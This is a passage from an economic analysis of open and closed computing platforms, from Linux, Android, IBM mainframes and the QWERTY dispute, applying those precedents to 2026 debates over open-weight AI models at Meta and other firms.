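The best figures on Linux's rise come from the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers that an independent project publishes twice a year. Unix once ran 96 per cent of the machines on the list (Hemsoth, 2013, *Linux Foundation Maps Top500 Run*). Linux first appeared on it in 1998, passed 90 per cent in 2010, and ran 476 of the 500 machines in June 2013, according to Libby Clark of the Linux Foundation. By November 2020 it ran all of them, It's FOSS reported. Supercomputers are a favourable case for Linux, however, because their owners employ engineers who want to alter the operating system, and a fee for every processor would be very expensive.

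Counts of ordinary servers are less reliable because sales figures miss free downloads. According to the research firm IDC, Linux shipments were growing faster than those of any other server system by 2000, but a Gartner analyst told Wilcox that large companies were still only looking at Linux. In 2019, a Microsoft engineer disclosed that customers of Microsoft's cloud service were using Linux more than Windows.

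Linux did not displace Windows on desktop computers. Spolsky pointed out in 2002 that people who switch to a free replacement for Microsoft Office still have to change their habits and files. Moving from Unix to Linux was much easier, so Linux's displacement of Unix is weaker evidence about systems whose replacements are less compatible.

### Android's open code and closed services

Google released Android's Linux kernel under the GPL, as the kernel's existing licence required, and most of the rest of Android under a looser licence that lets phone makers keep their changes private. But Google's app store, Maps, Gmail and YouTube are closed. Google Play Services, a program that many apps depend on for sign-in, maps and notifications, is also closed, and those apps may not work properly on a phone without it.

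Google used the closed apps to control what phone makers did with the open code. A manufacturer that wanted the app store had to install other Google apps, including search, and promise not to sell phones running versions of Android that Google had not approved. The European Commission fined Google over these terms in 2018. Google did not need to charge for Android because it earned money from search advertising and app commissions, and each cheap Android phone brought it more of both.

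In 2019 the American government restricted what American firms could supply to Huawei, then one of the largest phone makers. Huawei could still build phones with Android's published code, but it could not put Google's apps on new models. Its phones kept selling in China, where Google's store does not operate, but lost most of their buyers in Europe. American limits on its chip supply hurt it further from 2020, but phones without Google's store were already hard to sell to Europeans who relied on Google's services.

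### Who profited, and who became more independent

Linux and Android both made an operating system cheap, and the money went to whoever controlled a related product that customers still had to pay for. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, draws this lesson from the history of open-source software and applies it to AI. He notes that Amazon's cloud business sold access to open programs it did not own, and that Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, came to offer it on its own cloud. The GPL lets a cloud company keep its improvements private, because customers use the software on the company's computers without receiving a copy. The company can also charge for features that work only on its service, so customers may find it expensive to switch clouds even if they are free to switch operating systems.

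Taboga adds that the firms whose main product became cheap did lose money, even where the industry as a whole grew. He writes that the users who gained most from open code had their own engineers, ran software on a very large scale, or needed to keep data on their own machines, and wanted to fix problems without waiting for a supplier. The supercomputer laboratories fit this description, as did the makers of networking products who stopped paying AT&T once Berkeley published its code, and the Chinese phone makers who sell Android at home without Google.

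Users with few engineers can benefit too, if others are free to step in. Many organisations ran CentOS, a free copy of Red Hat's Linux. In December 2020 Red Hat, by then part of IBM, announced that it would end support for the current version eight years early. Within seven months two new groups had released free replacements, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux, and users could move to either with little work. In 2023 Red Hat stopped publishing its product's exact source code and supplied it only to customers. It could not withhold the code from paying customers as well, as IBM had done with its mainframe software in 1983, because the GPL entitles everyone who receives Linux to its source.

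## Does openness speed up innovation, and who earns the money?

The IBM PC and Linux were both open and spread quickly, but the PC also had IBM's name on it, and Linux was free and ran on cheap machines. We cannot separate the effects of these causes by studying the history of one platform. Economists have tried to separate them by comparing many platforms at once, or by comparing markets that a court opened with markets it left alone.

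### Access and control in handheld computers

The handheld organisers that preceded smartphones make a good test, because many systems competed at once and their owners opened them to different degrees. In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, Boudreau (2010) used data on 21 of these systems from 1990 to 2004 to compare how quickly new devices appeared when owners gave independent hardware makers more or less access, and when owners also gave up control of the operating system. Palm, which made the best-known organisers of the late 1990s, did both. It licensed its operating system to Sony and others, and in 2003 it split off the software business as a separate company.

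Granting access sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the owner gave and how. Giving up control as well still helped, but the additional effect was about a tenth as large. A system that had been getting two new devices a year might have got as many as ten after the owner granted access, and perhaps one more if the owner also gave up control. Anyone who cites Linux to show that openness speeds up innovation should say which kind of openness they mean, because Linux offers both and most of the measured gain came from access.

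The main weakness of this evidence is that platform owners chose when to open. An owner who expects demand to rise has more reason to let other manufacturers in, and in that case some of the new devices would have appeared anyway. Counting devices also gives a near-copy the same weight as a real improvement. In an earlier paper on the same industry, *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?*, Boudreau separated the two main kinds of improvement and found that changes affecting the whole system at once did better under tight, integrated control. The first Macintosh was such a change, since its screen, mouse and software had to arrive together.

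In *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* (2017), Boudreau reports that most of the successful platform owners in early mobile computing opened up to outside developers while continuing to coordinate the system themselves.

### AT&T's patents after 1956

A court order avoids part of the problem, because the owner does not choose when to open. In 1949 the American government accused AT&T's Bell System of shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. The Bell System included the manufacturer Western Electric, Bell Laboratories, and local companies that served more than 80 per cent of American telephones. The settlement of January 1956 kept the Bell System intact but largely confined it to telecommunications. The settlement also required it to license all its existing patents without royalties, including the many unrelated to telephones.

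Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents and matched patents from other companies. Citations are a rough measure of follow-on work because inventors cite the patents they build on. In their 2017 working paper, they put the increase in citations at 17 per cent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies. The increase lasted, but it appeared only outside telecommunications.

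The reason seems to be that a firm needs customers as well as patents. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a maker of telephone exchanges could use Bell's inventions for free and still have hardly anyone to sell to. Other electronics firms did not have this problem. Telex was in a similarly good position when it competed with IBM, because DuPont could buy tape drives from any maker.

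The 17 per cent may overstate the gain, because some inventors may simply have switched from other companies' patents to Bell's free ones. Suppose a Bell patent and its match would each have drawn 10 citations. If free licences attract new inventors, Bell's patent might draw 11.7 and its match still 10, a rise of 17 per cent. If some inventors only switch from the match to Bell's patent, the figures might be 10.8 and 9.2. The gap is again about 17 per cent, but the total is still 20 and there is no extra invention. Switching is less likely to explain the whole effect because young and small firms played a large part in it, and Bell's patents would otherwise have kept them out. Patents are also only an indirect measure of useful products.

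### Software firms after the Microsoft case

The American government's case against Microsoft, settled in 2001, is closer to a dispute over a modern platform. Microsoft sold the operating system that many companies ran on their servers. It also sold some of the infrastructure software that ran on that system, competing with firms that depended on its platform. Microsoft bundled its own programs with the operating system and made them work especially well with it, and the settlement restrained these practices.

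*Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform* (Thatchenkery and Katila, 2022) compares markets where Microsoft had a large share before the antitrust case with markets where it had a small one. If the settlement had an effect, it should have been largest in the first group. Suppose patents rise from 10 to 16 a year where Microsoft was strong and from 10 to 12 where it was weak. An increase of 2 would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the settlement is the other 4. The sample was 78 public American companies, according to the Strategic Management Society's *SMJ authors address the complexity of competition and innovation in platform ecosystems*.

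Innovation rose in the markets that Microsoft had dominated, especially among firms with small market shares. Those firms' profits fell, and they fell most at the firms that innovated most. The number of firms entering did not rise. Thatchenkery and Katila suggest that the small firms had relied on Microsoft more than they realised, for compatibility, for access to customers, and perhaps for keeping competitors from crowding into the same product.

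A simpler explanation is that more competition usually means lower profits. In that case, customers may have gained what the firms lost, and the settlement did what it was meant to do. The study was not designed to measure what customers paid, so it cannot show whether this happened. Nor does it show that customers got better software, because the increase was in patenting. The two researchers distinguish patenting from product innovation in an article reprinted in Competition Policy International's *The Surprising Consequences of Antitrust Actions Against Big Tech*. The settlement also came just after the technology crash of 2000, and the method removes the effect of the crash only if it hit both groups of markets equally.

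### Which customers stayed with IBM

Lock-in is harder to measure than patents, because a customer who buys from the same firm again may be trapped or merely satisfied. In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (1990; journal version 1993), Greenstein compared successive years of the American government's inventories of its own computers to work out which mainframes federal offices had bought between 1972 and 1983. He then used more than 550 of these purchases, from offices that previously had at most one supplier, to estimate how an office's existing equipment affected its choice among the five largest makers.

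A maker whose computer was already in the office had a large advantage. The model's coefficient for this was above 2, which multiplies a maker's odds against each rival by more than seven. Among five otherwise equal makers, already having a computer in the office raises a maker's chance of winning the order from 20 per cent to about 65 per cent.

IBM was a strange exception. Surveys of private companies found that about 90 per cent of IBM's customers stayed with it, compared with 60 to 80 per cent for other makers, but among federal offices IBM's customers were less loyal than its rivals'. People in the trade blamed Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who was believed to hold up federal purchases from IBM where he could.

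Greenstein found that most of the difference came from IBM's own products. Offices with a System/360 or System/370 chose IBM again about as often as other makers' customers chose their own supplier. Offices that had only older IBM machines, mostly from the 1400 series, behaved almost as if they had never bought from IBM. They had to convert their programs even if they stayed with IBM. Their behavior is good evidence that compatibility, and not just habit or good salesmanship, keeps customers with a supplier.

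Greenstein warns that nobody can fully separate switching costs from unmeasured satisfaction in data like these. Offices still using a 1400 in the 1970s may also have differed from the others in ways the inventory doesn't record. Once an office had one machine, the number and value of its machines had little effect on its choice, which doesn't fit well with the usual view that customers become more locked in as they accumulate programs. This suggests that switching costs came mostly from one-time work, such as training staff and setting up the operating system. Federal purchasing rules were also unusual and may have weakened effects that a private company would have felt.

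### What spreadsheet buyers paid for compatibility

Lotus 1-2-3 was the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s, and its users knew its menus well. Other firms could offer the same menus, so the prices of rival products give some idea of how much buyers valued that familiarity. In *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996) studied spreadsheets sold from 1987 to 1992 with a hedonic model, which treats a product's price as the sum of what buyers pay for each feature.

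Spreadsheets with Lotus's menus cost 46 per cent more on average than otherwise similar ones. Popularity also raised prices, by about 0.75 per cent for every 1 per cent more users. Lotus had good reason to want the menus for itself, and it sued Borland for copying them, but an appeals court decided in 1995 that copyright did not protect them.

These figures are approximate. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer estimated the model from list prices, though it also predicted actual market prices well. They say the size of each effect varied with the products they included and the form of the equation. Their 1993 version put the premium for Lotus's menus at about 30 per cent. If a product is popular because it is better in some way that the list of features misses, the model would also count that quality as a network effect.

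Prices still fell in these years by an average of 16 per cent a year after adjusting for product improvements, or by more than half over five years. Lock-in made some products more expensive than others, but the prices of all of them fell steeply.

Lotus's advantage also depended on the platform it ran on. In the 1993 version, Brynjolfsson and Kemerer estimated that Lotus could charge $272 extra for its products on DOS but only $65 on other systems. As buyers moved to Windows, where every program had similar menus, knowing Lotus's commands was worth less. Microsoft had changed the operating system, so most users had to learn something new anyway, and rivals did not have to persuade contented DOS users to give up 1-2-3.

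### Why challengers come from a neighbouring market

Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein found the same pattern on a larger scale in a 1999 study of about thirty years of competition in the computer industry. They argued that challengers seldom beat an established platform by attacking it directly, because its customers have programs and skills that tie them to it. New platforms started with customers whom the leader served badly or not at all, and competed for the leader's main customers only after building up their own software, sales and experience. Digital Equipment sold minicomputers to laboratories and engineers who had little use for an IBM mainframe. Personal computers began with hobbyists and small offices, and eventually a network of small machines could do work that had needed a large one.

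RCA and General Electric did badly competing directly with IBM's mainframes. RCA's computers were compatible with System/360 and General Electric's were not, but both companies had left the business by the early 1970s. Amdahl did better, but its customers still ran IBM's operating system, so they had changed hardware supplier without leaving IBM's platform. Compaq also succeeded without displacing the platform it copied, though clones like these can still take the profit from the platform's owner.

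When different firms lead in different layers of a platform, as Microsoft and Intel did alongside IBM, each is well placed to enter the others' markets because it already has the customers. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this arrangement divided technical leadership and count it among the reasons competition in computing became much fiercer.

The argument's weakness is that it rests on few displacements, and a neighbouring market is easy to recognise once a challenger has come out of it. Linux fits the argument only partly. It came from cheap PCs, a neighbouring market to Unix workstations, but it won by copying Unix as closely as its developers could.

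Leading firms usually see a new market coming. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) attributes their failure to keep it to assets that the old and new businesses must share, such as the company's reputation and its relations with customers and distributors. IBM succeeded in personal computers while the PC team could ignore the company's usual rules. Once the PC became important, the mainframe business had a legitimate interest in how IBM sold and supported it, and the two businesses needed different things. Microsoft had a similar conflict in the 1990s because its web browser was more useful if it ran everywhere, while Windows was more valuable if the browser did not.

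### The QWERTY dispute

If customers can be trapped by their own habits, some markets should be stuck with an inferior standard. The most famous possible example is the typewriter keyboard. In a 1985 article, the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout had won by accident. Christopher Sholes and his partners arranged the letters in the early 1870s partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Touch typists then learned the layout, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned the layout that employers had. By the time better mechanisms had fixed the jamming, QWERTY was too entrenched to replace.

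As evidence that the result was inferior, David cited a rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936. US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that typists who switched to it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the Dvorak keyboard experiments in 1990 and found them poor. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard, raising their speed from 32 words a minute to 56. A second group of 18 took further training on QWERTY and improved only from 29 to 37. But the two groups differed in ability, and the Navy had not measured their starting and finishing speeds in the same way. Dvorak, who stood to gain from his patent, was serving in the Navy as an expert on this kind of study. A more careful test for the government's General Services Administration in 1956 found that typists needed more than 25 days,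 at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed on the new layout. QWERTY typists who spent a similar time practising improved more. Dvorak's supporters have accused Earle Strong, who ran that test, of prejudice. Later ergonomic work put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent.

Whether the market made a mistake depends on those numbers. If retraining takes 100 hours and the new layout saves 5 per cent of typing time, a typist recovers the retraining time after 2,000 hours of typing. That takes 400 working days at five hours a day, and more than five years at one hour a day. The Navy's figures imply that employers had been foolish for decades not to switch, while the later figures imply that most had been sensible.

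Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about keyboards. Apple put a switch for the Dvorak layout on the Apple IIc in 1984, and any modern computer can change layout in its settings. Typists can now switch without buying a new machine or waiting for others to switch, but hardly anyone does. This doesn't refute the theory that a market can get stuck with something much worse than its alternative, and David's other point, that small early events can settle a standard, holds even if the standard is a good one. But QWERTY was for a long time the main example of a costly mistake that no one could correct, and without it the case for such mistakes rests mostly on models. Liebowitz and Margolis argued in a 1999 book that markets seldom settle on one winner simply because it was ahead, and that lasting leaders usually owe their position more to low costs and good management.

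### Who profits from opening

The standard answer comes from David Teece, who argued in 1986 that someone who invents an easily copied product will earn little from the product itself, because competition drives its price down to its cost. The money goes to whoever owns the other things customers need to use it, particularly if those things are hard to copy and made for that product. Teece's best-known case was the CT scanner, invented by EMI, a British electronics and record company. Hospitals also needed training, servicing and a supplier they trusted. General Electric already had these, and within a few years it led the market and EMI had left it. Similarly, after Compaq copied IBM's PC, the money went to Microsoft and Intel, because customers still needed Microsoft's operating system and Intel's processor.

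An owner who opens a platform therefore needs to keep back something scarce, but one who keeps back too much attracts nobody. Joel West's *How open is open enough?* describes two compromises that firms tried around 2000. Apple completely opened the core of its new Macintosh operating system, much of which was already free software, and published it as Darwin. It kept the other three-quarters or so closed, including the graphical interface. Sun let anyone read and change all of Java's code, but commercial users had to pay royalties and pass Sun's compatibility tests.

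Caution had drawbacks for both Apple and Sun. Darwin was of little interest to ordinary users without Apple's interface, and by December 2002 the independent group that maintained it could identify only 48 contributors. West points out that having fewer contributors also meant less benefit for Apple. Apple could accept this because it wanted to sell Macintoshes and did not depend on Darwin. Java spread very widely, but Sun still made most of its money from computers and services. Bill Joy, Sun's chief scientist, had ruled out a licence like Linux's because he would "lose control" of code that had cost millions.

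West also explains why many studies look at how platforms spread but few look at what their owners earned. Adoption and market share are easy to find, while the return on a particular platform is usually hard to pick out of a company's accounts. Judged by market share alone, the Macintosh was a failure for most of its life and Android has beaten the iPhone.

Nearly all this evidence also comes from firms that did well enough to leave records. Suppose 100 firms open their platforms and 10 of them prosper, while 20 keep theirs closed and 5 prosper. A historian who knows only about the firms that prospered would count twice as many open successes as closed ones, although the closed firms were two and a half times as likely to succeed. West admits that his conclusions may not apply to firms whose closed platforms had failed, or to newcomers with no platform to open. The antitrust studies have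 a similar limit. Governments sue firms like AT&T and Microsoft because they are dominant, and forcing a weak firm to open its platform might have no effect.

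## How are these precedents used to argue about AI developers?

People who argue about AI usually cite Linux, the iPhone and MS-DOS, and rarely the economists' measurements. They sometimes draw opposite lessons from the same product. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, uses the iPhone to argue that companies suffer when they build on a platform someone else controls, while others use it to argue that customers like what a company can offer when it controls the platform.

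### Zuckerberg and Linux

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay explaining why Meta released the weights of its Llama models. Gruber (2024), who writes mainly about Apple, quotes the central passages. The argument has four premises:

1. Linux beat the closed versions of Unix because many companies used it and built things for it. Llama needs the same support, and will not get it if only Meta uses it.
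2. AI development will stay competitive, so publishing any one model gives away no great advantage.
3. Companies that depend on a closed platform pay for it. Apple taxes developers, applies arbitrary rules and blocks products that Meta would like to offer.
4. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away costs it little.

Zuckerberg concluded that Meta should publish its models and that Llama could become the industry's standard. *Contra Zuckerberg on ‘Open Source AI’*, a critical reply, says he was also betting that open models would eventually be better than closed ones.

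Many companies improved Linux, but the Linux premise leaves out that cheap PCs and the lawsuit over BSD also helped it spread. The GPL required companies that distributed an improved version to share the improvement. Meta's licence for Llama had no such rule, so a company that improved Llama could keep the result to itself.

Gruber accepts that nobody seems able to keep a lead in language models, but he thinks programming languages are a better comparison than Linux. Dozens of programming languages are in use, and nearly all are open source, including those that companies lead. On that comparison, open models could become normal without Llama or any other model becoming the standard.

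Gruber is less patient with the complaint about Apple. He asks which products Apple has blocked, and why Meta hasn't offered them on Android, which is much more open. The question is fair, but Meta's users message each other across both kinds of phone, so a feature that works on only one is of little use to the company. Gruber also thinks the iPhone's system has stayed popular because of Apple's control. That control has certainly been profitable for Apple, but it is much harder to show that customers bought iPhones because of it.

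### Meta's record since 2024

Meta did not keep to this policy for long. In 2026 it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. The year before, it had hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, in a deal worth $14.3 billion.

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a second essay, in which he called concentration the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it offered (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

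Meta kept the promise on 15 October, when it released the weights as Muse Spark Open. By then it had launched a stronger, closed model, Muse Wonder. Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

The terms get stricter as the models get better. Kitson reports that Glimmer came with a permissive licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use the larger model for free. Nobody outside Meta can download Muse Wonder. Chen (2026) sums up the October release in the headline *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

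This is closer to what Apple did with Darwin than to Linux. Linus Torvalds does not keep a better version of Linux for himself, whereas Meta's outside developers work on a model at least one step behind Meta's own. Wang's explanation is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's 2024 premise that publishing any one model gives away little. If that were true of Muse Wonder, performance would be no reason to hold it back. The premise about revenue is also weaker now that Meta offers developers access to its models through its own service, the Meta Model API.

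One explanation is that companies open their models when they are behind. Nolan suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers of closed models. But Meta was also behind when it launched Muse Spark as a closed product, so this explains only some of Meta's decisions.

### The July letter and its signatories

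The companies that wrote to American policymakers in July 2026 drew a more modest conclusion from the same history. They wrote that open-source pioneers in the 1980s had challenged the belief that software advances only under tight control, and that open software now supports most of the internet. They said that the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI, and that open weights would widen access, increase competition and keep customers from being locked in. They concluded that the government should avoid premature restrictions on open models and fund computing power and data for researchers and startups.

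They asked only that the United States not ban or discourage open weights, as M. G. Siegler points out in *Thoughts on "Open" Models*, a commentary on the letter. They did not argue that closed models would lose, so their case needs less support from the history of Linux than Zuckerberg's essay does. That history only has to show that open software did a lot of good alongside closed software, and it does.

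The comparison is weaker on safety. The signatories say that open-source software showed transparency can be safer than secrecy, because many people can find and fix faults. But they concede that nobody can take back model weights once they are published, which is the main objection of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including IBM, Microsoft, Meta, the Linux Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia itself. More joined within days, including Google and OpenAI, whose best models are closed. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic or Apple.

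Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run. Microsoft rents out the computers that run them, although it also owns about a quarter of OpenAI. IBM sells consulting and, through Red Hat, business software, so it gains from cheap models much as it gained from cheap Linux. Anthropic, which refused to sign, also has a financial interest, since it sells access to closed models.

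These interests explain which layer the signatories want to open, but they don't make the argument wrong. Siegler notes that Nvidia has not published the code of CUDA, the software programmers use to run their work on its chips. IBM likewise kept much of its software closed while it supported Linux.

### Wheeler's ladder

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, draws on the history of the internet to argue that openness helps newcomers grow but does not last by itself. He makes this argument in *From open internet to open intelligence* (Brookings, 2026), adapted from a speech at the European Parliament.

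Today's large internet companies grew by using standards and networks that were open to anyone, and many of them campaigned for that access. Once they dominated their markets, they closed their own systems, denying newcomers the kind of access they had relied on. The same companies now lead in AI, which depends on data, computing power and models, and they can restrict access to each. Wheeler concludes that governments should guarantee access to all three before the market settles.

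The history of IBM's mainframes fits quite well with the idea that companies close an open platform once others depend on it. IBM let customers and software firms read its source code for years, and stopped in 1983, when many of them had come to rely on it. The history of the PC fits badly, because when IBM tried to close the platform in 1987, customers bought from Compaq and others instead.

A critic could also reply that OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the old internet giants, so newcomers can still reach the top. Wheeler could answer that both needed the giants' money. Taboga notes that Amazon has invested in both, Google's parent Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

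### Both kinds survive

Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, first compared open AI models to the VHS videocassette. VHS beat Betamax, which many people thought was technically better, because JVC, which owned VHS, licensed it widely and other companies built up the market around it. On this view, open models do not have to be the best to succeed if they are good enough, cheaper and available everywhere.

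But according to Ma (2026), in *The war between competing AI models*, Cox thinks AI will most likely end up like smartphones, where Apple's controlled and expensive system exists alongside the larger and more adaptable Android. He expects each kind of model to restrain the other, with open ones holding down prices and closed ones setting the standard for quality and safety.

The smartphone comparison is weak because it considers only the two systems that survived. BlackBerry and Microsoft's Windows Phone competed in the same market and disappeared. Android is also a doubtful example of an open system surviving, because Google pays for it out of search advertising and controls the services that most customers expect. The comparison therefore suggests that an open model can last if a rich company has some other reason to pay for it, but it doesn't show who would pay for other open models.

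### How paid software outlived free software

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, makes the most detailed case that open and closed systems both survive. As free software spread in the 1990s, sellers of paid software feared it would wipe out their profits. Thirty years later both exist and are profitable, which Taboga attributes to four mechanisms.

- **Different customers.** Most organisations without their own engineers wanted a finished product and somebody to call when it failed. Few buyers of AI services today have the chips, specialist staff and testing systems to turn downloaded weights into a working service.
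- **Products around the product.** Sellers of paid software moved into databases, security, identity checks and consulting. An AI developer can do the same, because customers buy a model along with the program that directs it, the tools it can use, a search system for current information, the computers that run it, and contractual promises about reliability and data.
- **Growing demand.** Free web-server software made websites cheap to build, and the new websites needed paid databases and cloud computing.
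- **Joining in.** Some sellers adopted the free product and earned money around it. Oracle, which sells databases, acquired the developer of MySQL, a free alternative. Similarly, OpenAI and Google now publish some open-weight models while keeping their best ones closed.

Taboga adds that open weights are not a "volunteer commons", because companies pay for expensive training runs and publish the results for strategic reasons. This seriously limits the comparison with Linux, because IBM shared its cost with many other firms, whereas a company that publishes a model usually pays the full cost itself.

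The four mechanisms help explain why Microsoft and Oracle survived, but they fit Sun less well. Sun sold Unix on its own machines and lost out when Linux did the same job on cheaper ones. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Microsoft or Sun depends on how much they can sell besides the model. Taboga accepts that firms that depend mostly on the model could lose a great deal.

Share prices offer a partial test. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best closed ones, and planned to publish its weights. Over the two trading days after 15 July, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, Chinese firms that mainly develop models, fell 35.1 and 17.1 per cent. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses in shopping, games and cloud computing, fell only 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. Futures tied to the value of Anthropic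 and OpenAI, neither of which had listed its shares, fell 1.8 and 5.0 per cent.

Taboga warns that other news was also moving prices at the time, including company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran. The pattern still fits the idea that a developer needs something besides its model. But Zhipu and MiniMax had published open weights themselves, so the firms that suffered most from a new open model were other developers of open models. Within days, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computers to serve them.

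### The labs as Apple and Microsoft

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is more confident about the closed developers. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, he describes them as a mix of Apple and Microsoft. Like Apple, they sell an integrated product that is very hard to copy, and like Microsoft, they sell subscriptions across the whole economy.

Lambert's main evidence is the success of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. He argues that people who depend on them at work will pay for the best one, just as many consumers pay for an iPhone. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to be worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in five to ten years. He also expects open models to support a larger economy overall, but one with thin margins and many more companies sharing the money, much like the PC clone business.

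Lambert's iPhone comparison is weakest for the workplace, where the argument relies on it most. The iPhone succeeded partly because people chose their own phones. Companies mostly bought PCs, even though the Macintosh, like the iPhone, was better integrated. Lambert would presumably reply that a better computer saved an office worker a little time, while a better coding agent can do much of the job. If that is right, employers have far more reason to pay for the best model than they did to buy Macintoshes.

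### Owners who change the rules

In June 2026 Andrew Ng, who led an early AI research team at Google and now backs AI startups, argued in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (Ng, 2026) that developers should not build on a platform whose owner can suddenly change the terms. He was responding to two events. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on using it to build competing language models. At first it secretly weakened the model's answers to such users, and it became open about this only after they protested. Then the American government restricted exports of the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone.

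Ng accepted the limits on hacking and biological weapons. But he asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. He argued that platforms succeed when people see them as stable partners. Countries and companies that have seen access disappear will look for suppliers who cannot cut them off, as China did with semiconductors when the United States limited its supply.

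Two precedents support Ng's prediction. AT&T's deal with Sun in 1987 drove other computer makers to look for a Unix they could control, and IBM's new terms for the PS/2 drove Compaq and its allies to design their own bus. But Apple has changed its App Store rules many times and developers have stayed, because they had no other way to reach iPhone owners. IBM's customers could buy from other makers, and the old design was as good for most purposes. So Ng's prediction depends on how good the alternatives are, and he concedes that it "remains to be seen" how well other countries will do at training frontier models.

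Open weights remove only part of the risk of depending on outside suppliers. *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, by the insurance company Armilla, points out that a customer who runs a model independently no longer has to fear that its developer will withdraw it or raise the price. The customer may still depend on a cloud company, chips that governments restrict, outside security updates and the licence terms.

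### Nadella's essay

Ng ended by praising "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", an essay that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published on 14 June 2026. Climateer Invest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reprints much of it.

Nadella claims that AI models can absorb what a company's staff know and turn it into a commodity. He argues that if a few models did this in every industry, they would capture most of the value, and society would not tolerate the result. His precedent is the early period of globalisation, when the economic statistics looked fine while outsourcing emptied whole industrial regions. He therefore advises each company to build its own "learning loop", a system of private data, tests and records of past work that improves as staff use it. He says a company should be able to replace the model inside the loop without losing the knowledge built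 up there.

Nadella also appeals to Microsoft's past, saying that he grew up with platforms that "enable more value on top than is captured inside". Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) calls this idea the Gates Line. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said that being a trusted provider of such a platform was what Microsoft had "always done".

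Javaid Sofi makes the strongest reply in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, drawing on Microsoft's history. Sofi argues that if companies take Nadella's advice, models will become as interchangeable as PC clones, whose makers undercut one another while Microsoft profited from MS-DOS. The money will go to the cloud services that run the models and store the learning loops, and Microsoft owns one of the largest.

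A company that pays less for its model can pay more for its cloud service, just as cheaper PCs left buyers more to spend on the operating system. The harder it is for the customer to move to another cloud, the more of that saving the cloud provider can take. According to Sofi, the datasets and applications that companies build on one cloud can be expensive to move to another.

MS-DOS is an imperfect precedent. Nearly every clone maker had to buy its operating system from Microsoft, but Microsoft has only about 21 per cent of the cloud market. Amazon has 28 per cent and Google has 14 per cent. Cloud customers who can credibly threaten to switch providers should keep some of the saving.

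Sofi also uses Nadella's comparison with outsourcing to argue against him. Chinese workers received about 1 per cent of the price of an iPhone 7, and Apple received 42 per cent, because it owned the design, the brand and the relationship with the customer. In Sofi's view, interchangeable models would be in the position of the factory.

None of this makes Nadella's advice bad, and Sofi recommends following it. *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model* (Waters, 2026) offers a practical test, which is that a company that loses its AI capability when it changes models has only been renting it. Sofi would apply the same test to changing clouds.

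### Complaints from threatened incumbents

John Battelle, who reported on the software industry in the late 1980s, distrusts the people making these complaints. In July 2026 he wrote on Battelle Media that Nadella and Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, sounded like the heads of old software companies protesting about upstarts. Both had been warning customers that OpenAI and Anthropic would take their most valuable knowledge. Microsoft and Apple were once upstarts too, and Battelle recalled that Bill Gates "borrowed" DOS from Digital Research, then the fourth-largest software company, and that Steve Jobs borrowed the ideas behind the Macintosh from Xerox.

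The history is slightly imprecise, since the DOS that Microsoft bought only imitated Digital Research's system. The larger problem is that a self-interested complaint can still be true. Battelle himself had agreed with most of Nadella's essay in June. His main objection was that individuals should also have the control over their knowledge that the essay offered companies.

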